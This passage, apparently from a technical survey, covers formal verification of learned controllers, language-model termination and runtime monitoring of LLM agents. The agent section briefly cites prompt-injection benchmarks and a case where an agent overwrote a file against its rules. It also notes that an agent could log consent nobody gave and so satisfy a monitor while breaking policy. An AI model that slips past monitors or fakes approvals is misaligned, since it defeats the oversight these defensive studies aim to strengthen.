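|x + u(x)| ≤ |x| − 0.05 whenever 0.1 < |x| ≤ 1.

A network verifier can check this like any other precondition and postcondition, and the idle controller u = 0 fails the check. Any network that passes will bring the robot to the target within 18 steps. Every ranking argument gives a deadline like this when V has an upper limit over the starting states.

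Control engineers have long used a similar function, called a Lyapunov function. It is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. It proves asymptotic stability, meaning that runs starting near the resting point stay near it and converge to it. For the robot, |x| is also a Lyapunov function, with the resting point x = 0. The robot never reaches 0 exactly, because halving a nonzero number doesn't give zero, but it eventually enters every target around 0, however small.

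These conditions don't include a fixed ε. But if the controller and the physics are continuous and the region outside the target is closed and bounded, a decrease that is positive everywhere in that region has a smallest value, which can serve as ε.

#### A push that defeats liveness but not safety

Suppose a steady draught pushes the robot 0.06 metres to the right at every step:

x' = 0.5x + 0.06.

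A robot that starts at 1 moves to 0.56, 0.34 and 0.23, and then approaches 0.12, where the push cancels the correction. It never gets within 0.1 of the centre line. The safety proof still holds, because |x| ≤ 1 remains an invariant. The ranking argument fails at 0.12 because V no longer falls there.

A disturbance of up to W can cancel that much of the decrease, so the ranking argument works only if W is below 0.05. The safety requirement holds for W up to 0.6, twelve times that limit. With W = 0.04, the certified decrease shrinks to 0.01 per step and the certified arrival time grows to 90 steps, though the slowest run takes six steps. If the draught of 0.06 is unavoidable, engineers can change the controller or accept a wider target. With the target widened to |x| ≤ 0.15, V falls by at least 0.015 per step and the robot arrives within 57 steps.

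By contrast, a robot that starts on the left, at −1, moves to −0.44, −0.16 and then −0.02, which is inside the target, but drifts out the other side a few steps later. It meets the requirement to reach the target but would fail a requirement to stay there. A ranking function proves only that the robot reaches the target. Proving that it stays also requires an invariant inside the target that the robot enters.

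### Training a certificate

*Reach-while-avoid* tasks combine both kinds of requirement: the system must reach a goal and must not enter an unsafe state on the way. Mandal and colleagues prove this with a single function V and two thresholds, β and a larger α:

- V ≤ β at every starting state.
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the goal where V ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

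If V also has a lower bound, every run reaches the goal. No run enters an unsafe state before then, because V starts at β or less and only falls, so it never reaches α. For the undisturbed robot, V = |x| meets the conditions with β = 1, α = 1.2 and ε = 0.05. The conditions do not restrict what a run does after it reaches the goal.

When nobody can write V down, researchers train a second network for it, as they do for barrier certificates. Training can only remove violations at the sampled states, whereas the proof needs the conditions to hold everywhere. A learner and a verifier therefore take turns:

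1. Train the controller and the certificate together, penalising every sampled state that violates a condition.
2. When no sampled state violates one, ask a verifier to look for a violation anywhere.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add nearby states to the training data and go back to step 1.
4. If no counterexample exists, stop. The controller and the certificate are proved correct.

This loop can keep finding counterexamples indefinitely, so Mandal and colleagues stopped each attempt after 12 hours.

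In 2024, this kind of proof was hard even for a small system. The spacecraft has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. Its controller had two layers of 20 units, and its certificate had two layers of 30. An ordinary certificate succeeded in one of 25 attempts, five for each of five starting regions. The successful attempt used the smallest region, a square extending 1 metre from the docking point in each direction.

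Two changes enlarged the certified region. First, the researchers fixed V by hand in the goal and in the unsafe region, so the network only had to learn V for the states between them. This extended the certified square to 3 metres in each direction. Second, they chained certificates together. One controller brings the spacecraft to the goal from nearby, and the next brings it from farther away into the region the previous certificate covers. A chain of five reached 11 metres in each direction and took about 5.7 hours to produce.

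These certificates imply a deadline too loose to be of much use. They require V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, so a fall of one unit could take ten million steps. In the initial simulations, all but the two smallest networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

Later work reduces what the verifier has to prove or improves how it proves it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds the certificate from networks that are positive away from the resting point whatever their weights, so only the remaining conditions need a proof. Its method can also enlarge the certified region without retraining, but the paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future research. *Hyperlyve* (2026) handles continuous-time systems by splitting a ReLU certificate into its linear pieces and checking the Lyapunov conditions on the pieces in parallel.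 Its motivation is that complete branch and bound often takes too much computation for complex systems with many variables.

#### Why training can enforce safety more easily

In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) show how safety and liveness requirements differ during training. They divide the state space into cells and the possible controllers into groups. For each cell, reachability analysis finds the groups that cannot lead to an obstacle. During training, a projection step moves the network's weights back whenever they leave the permitted groups, so every trained network is safe, even if training went badly.

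Sun and Shoukry could not enforce arrival in this way, because a series of permitted actions can take the system round in circles even if each one is harmless by itself. Their method trains within the groups that look likely to lead to the goal. It then has to verify the finished network and retrain some of its parts if it fails. They call the arrival requirement liveness, although its fixed horizon T makes it a deadline. Even with a deadline, arrival is hard to enforce because it depends on the whole series of actions.

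### When chance is involved

A disturbance that defeats liveness when it always pushes the same way may still let liveness hold with probability one when its direction is random. Suppose the draught pushes the robot 0.06 to the left or to the right, each with probability one half, independently at every step. In some possible runs the robot never arrives, such as the run in which every push goes right, but together these runs have probability zero.

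The proof again uses V = |x|, but now only the expected value of V has to fall. Outside the target, the expected fall is at least 0.04 per step. From x = 0.11, for example, the next state is 0.115 or −0.005, so the average of V is 0.06, a fall of 0.05. Since V starts at 1 or less and cannot go below zero, the robot reaches the target with probability one, after at most 1/0.04 = 25 steps on average. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a supermartingale, so certificates of this type are called supermartingale certificates.

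Many random systems have some chance of failing, so their certificates prove a minimum probability ρ of reaching the target before anything unsafe. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, use a nonnegative function C with these conditions:

- C ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- C ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, the expected value of C falls by at least ε at every step, except where C is already at least 1/(1 − ρ).

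For ρ = 0.88, the threshold 1/(1 − ρ) is about 8.3. The average of C starts at 1 or less and does not rise, so at most 12% of runs can reach the threshold, since a larger share would be enough to push the average above 1. The other runs, at least 88%, stay below the threshold, and they reach the target because C falls steadily in expectation.

Their test system is a robot with two state variables that crosses nine rooms on slippery floors. One certificate guaranteed a probability of at least 0.88 that the robot gets from the middle of one room to the middle of the next without touching a wall. This certificate can still give a guarantee if conditions in a known room change in some unknown way. If C is at least c throughout that room, a run enters it with probability at most 1/c, so the old certificate still proves a probability of at least 1 − 1/c, or the original ρ if that is smaller. In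 their example, the guarantee drops from 0.88 to 0.70. Certifying the changed system from scratch took 919 seconds on average, and reusing the old certificate took roughly a thousandth of that.

Guarantees weaken quickly when tasks follow one another. The four doorways on one route through the changed building had certified success probabilities of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, which multiply to about 0.34. Each number is a lower bound, so the robot may well do better than this, but no higher probability is proved for the whole route.

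Bounds can be low because the controller was trained without regard to its certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the two together for systems that move randomly in continuous time, using the certificate's conditions to adjust the controller. Its certificates prove a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − 1/β, which is 90% for β = 10.

### Goals with several stages

Some requirements combine several goals. A drone might have to visit four regions in any order, but stay out of region 4 until it has visited region 1. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express this by combining the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The standard method translates the formula into an automaton whose state q records progress, such as which regions the drone has visited. Verification then uses pairs (x, q) of a physical state and an automaton state, which reduces the requirement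 to a simpler one about which values of q a run reaches.

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) applies this to drones with a separate trained controller for each region. Every move from one automaton state to the next is a reach-while-avoid task. The method computes reachable sets for one controller until a whole set lies inside the required region, then starts the next task from that set. If a chain of such proofs leads to the automaton's final state, the mission succeeds from every starting state. The method covers linear dynamics and formulas that a finite run can confirm. Each stage has a known number of steps, so the proof also gives a deadline for completing the mission.

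Requirements that go on forever need a different certificate. A *Streett pair* (A, B) says that if a run visits A infinitely often, it must also visit B infinitely often. For an emergency line, A could be the states where a call is waiting and B the states where an operator answers one. A finite list of such pairs on an automaton can express any LTL formula. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, describe the certificate for one pair, a nonnegative function W that behaves like a fuel gauge:

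- In A but outside B, the expected value of W falls by at least ε.
- Outside both A and B, the expected value of W does not rise.
- In B, W may change in any way.

Each visit to A lowers a quantity that only B can raise. A run that kept visiting A without returning to B would exhaust that quantity, so such runs have probability zero.

The conditions need to hold only inside an invariant. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) uses invariants this way because computing the exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible. Its certificates also cover requirements that need to hold only with probability at least p.

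Finding W is the hard part. Abate and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning already computes a suitable function under the right reward. It estimates a value function, the total future reward expected from each state, with a reward multiplied by γ for each step of delay. If the undisturbed corridor robot receives a reward of 1 for every step in its target and γ = 0.9, its value is 10 in the target, where it will stay, and 10 × 0.9ᵏ when it is k steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives a ranking function that nobody had to design, with W = 3.44, 2.71, 1.9, 1 and 0 at four, three, two, one and zero steps from the target.

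The theorem assumes that the policy already satisfies the requirement with probability one, that the expected time to reach the rewarded states is bounded, and that the value function is exact. A trained network only approximates the value function, so a verifier would still have to check the conditions. The experiments used small grid worlds, where the researchers could compute exact values by solving equations.

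### What reinforcement learning can promise

All the proofs so far start from a model of the system. A reinforcement learner often has no model and must discover by trial what its actions do. Under the standard guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a policy within ε of the best one, after a number of trials that depends only on δ, ε and the numbers of states and actions.

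Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL objective has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary. An objective is finitary if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the charger within 20 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the charger" and "never hit the wall" are not. The theorem therefore rules out such a guarantee for liveness and for safety over an unlimited time.

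The proof uses two worlds that look alike. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two buttons. In the first world, one button leads to the goal h and the other to a dead end q, each with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second world the buttons are swapped. An agent that keeps pressing the button for h reaches it with probability one, while an agent that keeps pressing the other button never does. The agent can't tell which world it is in until a press moves it out of g.

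After N presses, the chance of having seen this is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC learner therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this example, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

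Researchers have worked around the theorem by changing one of its assumptions. The simplest change is to set a deadline, which makes the objective finitary. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that a deadline removes some distinctions. For example, "p holds again and again" and "p eventually holds for good" both mean that p holds at the last step.

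Alur and colleagues prefer discounting. Their version of "eventually p" gives a run the score λⁿ, where λ is below 1 and n is the step at which p first holds. For "always p", the run's score is 1 − λⁿ, where n is the step at which p first fails. Events far in the future then hardly affect the score, and Alur and colleagues prove that discounted objectives have a PAC learning algorithm.

Discounting changes what a requirement means. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, certain arrival after 100 steps scores 0.37. A gamble that arrives at once half the time and otherwise never arrives scores about 0.5, so training would favor the gamble. A system that stays safe for 500 steps and then crashes scores 0.993 on "always safe". Discounting also hides contradictions. No run can satisfy "always p, and eventually not p", but one that keeps p true for 69 steps and then breaks it scores almost 0.5. If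 the original requirement matters, a separate check after training has to establish that the system meets it.

Others keep the original meaning and assume some knowledge of the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) presents an algorithm that needs a recurrence time T from the user, long enough that a run of T steps almost certainly settles into its permanent behaviour and visits every state of that final loop twice. The algorithm builds a model of the environment from samples and treats any action it has tried too rarely as a sure success, which makes the agent try it. Given T, the number of samples grows only polynomially.

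A user who doesn't know T can calculate a limit for it from the smallest nonzero transition probability, but the limit can be enormous. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, Perez and colleagues' formula gives about 740 billion steps. This approach doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because it requires someone to supply a reliable value for T or for the smallest probability. If that value is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

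### Does a language model ever stop?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Whether it eventually produces the end token, which stops the text, depends on the decoding method, the rule that picks each token from the model's probabilities.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, started from the fact that if a model's internal values are bounded, as they are in common designs, the end token's probability never drops below some positive ξ. A program that samples tokens from the full distribution then continues past t tokens with probability at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so the program stops with probability one.

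Most software doesn't sample from the model's full probability distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a limit. If the end token is never among the candidates, the text never ends. Welleck and colleagues constructed a model in which the end token always ranks last. It stops with probability one under full sampling but runs forever under any of these three methods. This proves that such models exist but not that they are common. In experiments, trained models also produced texts far longer than any in the training data.

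Two remedies have been proposed. The first keeps the end token among the candidates at every step, which restores termination with probability one for top-k and nucleus sampling. The second, again a ranking argument, changes the model so that the probability of continuing is multiplied by at most 1 − ε at each token. With ε = 0.001, the end token's probability passes one half by about the 693rd token, so greedy decoding must choose it by then. The drawback of the second remedy is that it may cut an answer short only because it is long.

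#### Loops in current models

The problem of looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random. The rate was 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model it learned from looped in 4%. Harder problems caused more loops.

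Pipis and colleagues attribute the looping to how a model divides probability among steps when it can't tell which is right. Suppose the training examples make progress 70% of the time and start over 30% of the time, and progress can go in five directions that the model can't tell apart. The model gives each direction 14% and starting over 30%, so greedy decoding, which picks the most likely step, starts over every time. A higher temperature breaks the loop but doesn't correct the probabilities, so the small models' answers stayed longer than necessary. The researchers therefore call temperature a stopgap. They demonstrated this mechanism in small networks trained on an artificial task, but in real models they found only similar patterns.

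A repeated passage doesn't prove that a text will never end. Unlike the looping robot described earlier, a language model never returns to the same state, because its state includes all the text so far, which keeps growing. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has one category for outputs that a detector flagged as loops but that still ended naturally, and another for runs that reached their limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens without repeating themselves word for word, because the model was still correcting itself. A model's size alone doesn't reliably predict whether its output will end. Models with 26 and 31 billion parameters were prone to endless output on three of the study's prompts, whereas two smaller models ended at least 46 of every 48 long runs naturally.

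Developers now train models to avoid repetition loops. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, notes that each repetition makes the next one more likely. Its developers added a training stage that finds the token where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens from its own predictions at that point. This should make loops rarer, but it doesn't prove that any given text will end.

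It would be easier to prove that a model eventually stops if researchers knew what makes it stop. Training usually treats the end token like any other token, and Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, says that how models stop is not understood. Dräger trained small recurrent networks to copy a sequence a given number of times and then stop. In one type of network, the internal state encoded how much was left to write. In 94.4% of new cases, shifting that state made the network stop one copy early with the shortened text correct. A ranking function needs a countdown like this, but nobody has shown that large language models contain one.

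When an agent never finishes, the loop is often in the software around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 projects that use language-model agents and confirmed 68 failures in which an agent could run forever. In one, the program kept asking the model for a plan until it got a usable one, with no limit on attempts. The scan can't show how many such faults it missed.

A cap on tokens, attempts or time guarantees that the run stops, but not that it produces a result, because an agent stuck in a loop will reach the cap without one. A requirement such as "gives a complete answer within 8,000 tokens" covers both stopping and producing a result.

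## Checking properties while the model runs

The closed-loop proofs described so far need a model of the surroundings and a network small enough to bound. An agent built on a large language model usually has neither, because its network has billions of weights and its surroundings include customers, web pages and other companies' software. Engineers can still monitor each run as it happens.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart explain in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* why monitoring takes much less computation than proof. A proof must show that every possible run of the system is permitted, while a monitor only has to decide whether one particular run is permitted. This is still difficult because the monitor reads the run before it is finished.

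### Three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues give a requirement one of three values after each finite beginning of a run:

- Satisfied: every continuation meets the requirement.
- Violated: no continuation meets it.
- Undecided: some continuations meet it and others don't.

Two values would hide whether a run that has not violated a requirement still could. For example, if the requirement is "no payment before approval", a run with no approval and no payment so far could still violate it, but a run that began with an approval could not.

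A monitor for this requirement is an automaton with three states. It starts in "Waiting", and each step of the run moves it to the state in the table:

| State | Verdict | After an approval | After a payment | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Undecided | Approved | Breached | Waiting |
| Approved | Satisfied | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Breached | Violated | Breached | Breached | Breached |

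Once the automaton enters "Approved" or "Breached", it never leaves. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls such states traps. Any state with a definite verdict must be a trap, because no later step can change the verdict.

In the table, one approval covers every later payment, but the English sentence could also mean that each payment needs its own approval. In that case, a payment must move the automaton from "Approved" back to "Waiting", and the verdict in "Approved" becomes "undecided", since a later payment could still lack approval.

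Monitors like this are usually small. Bauer and colleagues generated them for a standard collection of specification patterns, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

### Requests that nobody answers

"Every request is eventually answered" needs only two states, if one answer settles all open requests:

| State | Verdict | After a request | After an answer | After any other step |
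|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing open | Undecided | Request open | Nothing open | Nothing open |
| Request open | Undecided | Request open | Nothing open | Request open |

Neither state can have a definite verdict, because an open request may still be answered no matter how long it has waited, and a later request may never be answered no matter how many were answered before it. Since both states always give the same verdict, the smallest equivalent monitor has a single state that always outputs "undecided", which is correct but useless for telling whether a run satisfies the property.

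A requirement is monitorable if, after any finite run, some continuation would produce a definite verdict. All safety properties are monitorable, and so is "the robot eventually reaches its charger", which a single visit confirms. Bauer and colleagues show that other properties are monitorable too, such as "the robot never hits the wall, and eventually reaches its charger". No finite run can confirm this property, and a robot that wanders forever without reaching its charger violates it without any finite evidence, but a collision at any point would prove a violation.

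A model of the system can rule out some continuations, which lets a monitor reach a verdict in more cases. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, builds such a model into the monitor. Without one, even an exact repetition in the log proves little. Bauer and colleagues point out that a log usually records only a few variables, so identical entries may come from different states.

The usual fix is to add a deadline. For "every request gets an answer within three steps", the state "Request open" becomes three states, with three, two and one steps left. Each step without an answer moves the monitor to the next state, and the third moves it to "Breached". Further requests don't restart the count, because the oldest one has the earliest deadline. The monitor still never reports "satisfied", since a later request could go unanswered, but it now detects every violation as soon as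 it occurs.

The end of a session can also serve as a deadline. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats a duty such as "confirm every refund" as pending while the agent works and as failed if the session closes without the confirmation. The verdict is definite, but it comes only after the refund has gone out.

### Stopping a run and editing it

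A monitor that can stop a run before a forbidden step does more than report violations. Fred Schneider, who had earlier helped to define liveness, worked out the limits of this power. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. He shows that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

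1. The mechanism observes one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. This excludes noninterference and other hyperproperties.
2. The mechanism can't see the future, and the program may halt at any moment. It must therefore reject a beginning that is unacceptable as it stands, even if later steps would have put it right.
3. Every rejection comes after finitely many steps.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids runs in which a customer pays and the seller never delivers. A mechanism that can only stop the run cannot usefully enforce this policy. Stopping the run after the payment causes the outcome that the policy forbids, and blocking every payment prevents anyone from buying anything.

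Later researchers studied monitors that can also suppress or insert steps, and proved that these can enforce some properties beyond safety. Such a monitor could hold back the payment until the delivery arrives and then release it. Every run seen outside the system then satisfies the policy. But this works only if the seller is willing to deliver before being paid. The monitor must also be able to produce whatever it inserts. It could satisfy "every request is eventually answered" by inserting "no answer available", but that answer would be useless to whoever made the request.

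Schneider also notes that a mechanism that stops runs cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a limit on waiting time. The monitor can detect that an answer is overdue, but stopping the program won't produce the answer or keep time from passing. Before relying on enforcement, an engineer therefore has to determine which events the monitor can prevent and which it can only observe.

Stopping also lets several mechanisms run side by side and together enforce all their policies, because ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property.

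### Shielding a learning agent

Blocking the last step before a violation may be too late, as with the car that can no longer stop in time. A shield blocks actions earlier, using a simplified model of the surroundings to compute which actions let the system stay safe afterwards. It restricts a reinforcement learner to those actions.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) treats this calculation as a game between the controller and its environment. A state is safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids forbidden states whatever the environment does. The calculation starts with all states that aren't forbidden. It then repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead to a forbidden or removed state, until no such state remains.

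Suppose a robot is d cells from a wall and crashes if d reaches 0. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, up to a maximum speed of 3, and then it moves as many cells as its speed. The floor is slippery, so whenever the robot moves it may slide one cell farther.

- In the first round, speed 2 is unsafe at d ≤ 2, because a braking robot still moves one cell and may slide another. Speed 3 is unsafe at d ≤ 3 for the same reason.
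- In the second round, speed 3 also becomes unsafe at d = 4 and d = 5. Braking there could leave the robot at speed 2 with only one or two cells to go.
- The third round removes nothing, so the calculation ends. Speed 3 needs at least 6 cells, speed 2 needs 3 and speed 1 needs 1.

When the robot has 6 cells left and a speed of 2, the shield allows it to brake or keep its speed but not to accelerate. The robot never hits the wall, even in its first minutes of training, when its choices are close to random. This guarantee holds only if the model of the floor includes everything that can happen on the real one.

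*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places the shield either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after the learner, where it replaces only unsafe actions.

A shield reduces reward whenever the best behaviour uses an action that the shield forbids. Suppose the robot starts at rest 10 cells away and earns more the sooner it gets within 2 cells. If it never slides, it needs at least 6 steps under the shield for the slippery floor, but could get there in 4 under a shield for a dry floor. The stricter shield also never lets the robot move from 2 cells away to 1, because a slide could cause a crash. If the robot's charger is in that last cell, it can get there only by an accidental slide from farther back, so no strategy that obeys the shield can guarantee the liveness requirement.

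Shields can relax this worst-case rule by tolerating a small probability of failure. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that lets the user set this probability in small grid worlds that contain lava or a pursuer. The software generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. The paper also reports that a shield that assumes a hostile pursuer helps learning, because the agent can concentrate on its task instead of discovering by trial and error how to escape.

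### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund 50 dollars on order 17". The software around the model carries out these calls, so it can check each one first. Nobody has a complete model of how a customer might respond, so these checks usually follow written rules instead of solving a game.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule is triggered by a bank transfer and requires the user's confirmation if the recipient is outside the family. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

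Agent-C adds explicit rules about the sequence of calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write policies with operators such as Before and After. For example, the agent may look up an order only after a search for the user has succeeded, and only if that user owns the order. A solver checks whether the run, with the proposed call added, could still continue in a way that obeys every rule. If the solver finds no such continuation, the verdict would be "violated" in the terms used above, so Agent-C rejects the call and the model has to try again.

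Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs and turns each rule into automata like the ones above. It separates assumptions about the surroundings from the agent's duties, so a report can show which failed. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it gives the model the rule that applied and, where possible, the step to take first.

The table compares agents with and without these checks. Agent-C's tasks come from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, and ContrAgent's come from SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow written procedures.

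| Study | Tasks and model | Violations | Legitimate tasks completed | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Household robot tasks | Up to 79% → 0% in ten hazard categories | 58.6% → 54.3% | Milliseconds |
| Kamath and colleagues | Retail service, Qwen3-32B | 62% → 0% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 333 → 480 s per task, averaged over retail and airline |
| Kamath and colleagues | Retail service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | Not given |
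| Xiao and colleagues | Seven service domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% → 2% | 91% → 90% | 0.135 s per task |

Agent-C's zero violations are expected, because it refuses every call that breaks its formal rules. Its effect on completed tasks is more informative, but the increases need careful interpretation because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy. An unrestricted agent therefore gets no credit for a task if it breaks the policy, even when it does what the customer wanted.

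Xiao and colleagues also tried two seemingly simpler alternatives. Putting the procedure in the prompt cut violations to 6% but reduced completed tasks to 64%, because the agent refused too often. Having a second language model judge every call cut violations to 2%, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted tasks. With a weaker agent, violations rose to 55% with the prompt but stayed at 2% with ContrAgent.

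A live test on one model may overstate how well the rules work, though. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the procedures, their rules caught only about 75% of them. Most of the missed runs broke parts of the procedures that no rule covered.

The rate of false blocks varies widely. On safe recorded runs, ContrAgent's rate was below 1% for 19 of 23 models and 4.5% for the worst model. Wang and colleagues' rules for a coding agent flagged 333 programs, but human reviewers found 58 of them harmless, including all 24 in the category "unsafe deserialization".

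Translating the rules can take up most of the checking time. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces the instructions that come with agent "skills", packaged procedures for particular jobs. It adds 4.38 seconds per run, 92.5% of which is spent on a single language-model call that turns the instructions into formal rules. Developers can store and reuse the translated rules. In one deployed skill, VIGIL found that an agent had broken a "never overwrite" rule by replacing an existing file.

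Language models can write rules for the other systems too. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules, which gave the same compliance and task completion as handwritten ones in a test with a small model. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for household robots were less complete. Wang and colleagues report about 96% precision but 71% recall, so few of their alarms were false, but the rules missed more than a quarter of the risky cases.

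### From tool calls to propositions

To check a formula such as "no payment before approval", a labeller must determine at every step whether the propositions "payment" and "approval" are true. This labelling is the weak point of the method, because the automaton follows its table exactly and one wrong label can put it permanently in the wrong state. If the labeller labels an ordinary message as an approval, the automaton moves to "Approved" and ignores every later payment. If it labels a balance enquiry as a payment, the automaton reports a violation that never happened.

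In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) mapped tools to classes using keywords in the tools' names, and got 47 of 54 names exactly right. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to detect approvals, also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. Across four different mappings, the share of harmless runs that set off an alarm ranged from 26% to 44%.

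Even a perfect mapping can't recover an event that the run doesn't contain. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the text the agent reads contains planted instructions. They checked the runs against five general rules, each requiring approval before some type of risky action. The rules caught 70% of the successful attacks but also fired on 29% of harmless runs. In AgentDojo the user writes only one message, at the start, so no approval can occur. A rule that requires approval before payment therefore flags every payment, and in the banking tasks the rules fired on 79% of harmless runs.

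Kekatos and colleagues got better results with a payment rule that uses more of the record, firing only if the payee has never appeared in earlier account data. False alarms on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, while the share of successful attacks caught fell from 79% to 70%. They also found that approvals are missing only in some benchmarks. In 52.5% of the τ-bench runs they examined, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

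One way to address the problem is to use only propositions that software can read directly from a tool call, such as the tool's name, the amount or the number of calls so far. Xiao and colleagues found that correcting the most influential proposition in their SOPBench rules by hand raised the share of violations caught from 75.1% to only 75.4%. Rules limited to directly readable propositions can't cover the meaning of free text, such as bad medical advice or a leaked secret in a paraphrase.

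Another approach is to query the surrounding systems. Agent-C checks the shop's database to see whether a refund is going to the original payment method, rather than relying on the customer's statements or the model's output. Consent is harder to check this way. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's confirmation, but the agent itself calls this tool. If it does so when the customer hasn't agreed, it breaks the policy while still satisfying the formal rule.

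For free text, a language model can supply the labels while an automaton tracks the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) divides the work this way because in its experiments language models were very effective at deciding single propositions but limited at reasoning about time. TemporalGuard, described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, turns each chat message into propositions and checks rules about the conversation so far.

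Small labelling errors add up over a long conversation. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of harmless messages as disclosing private data, and its errors are independent, about 39% of harmless 50-message conversations will set off an alarm. Requiring two such labels before raising an alarm would miss conversations with only one real disclosure.

Checking a deadline also requires a reliable time for each event in the record. None of the three agent-safety benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined has timestamps, so they had to write their own logs to test a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export at 48 hours. They propose that agent software record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data and an identifier that links each approval to its action.

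## Writing down a monotonicity constraint

The loan requirement says that if income rises and all else stays equal, the bank must not withdraw its approval. It is a 2-safety property, so its formula needs two inputs:

for all x and x′ in D: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Here f(x) is the network's score for applicant x, input i is income, and D is the set of applicants that the requirement covers. The bank approves anyone whose score reaches a cut-off c.

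Getting from the English sentence to this formula takes several choices, and each one can change what the network has to do.

### The choices behind the formula

Someone who knows lending has to choose the inputs and their directions. More income should help an applicant and more debt should hurt, so the last inequality is reversed for debt. Some inputs have no single direction. Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a hospital might require only that a risk score not fall as temperature rises above 37 °C.

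That limit belongs in the definition of D. A larger D makes the claim stronger, but it can also include people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and a counterexample among them may not matter.

The sentence requires only that the outcome not get worse, so the formula uses ≤. A strict version would require every rise in income to raise the score, and ReLU networks often fail it because they have flat regions. The small network from the first section, y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), is monotone in x₁ but outputs 0 at both (0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.6). A yes-or-no decision can't be strictly monotone over three or more income levels because it has only two values.

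#### Score or decision

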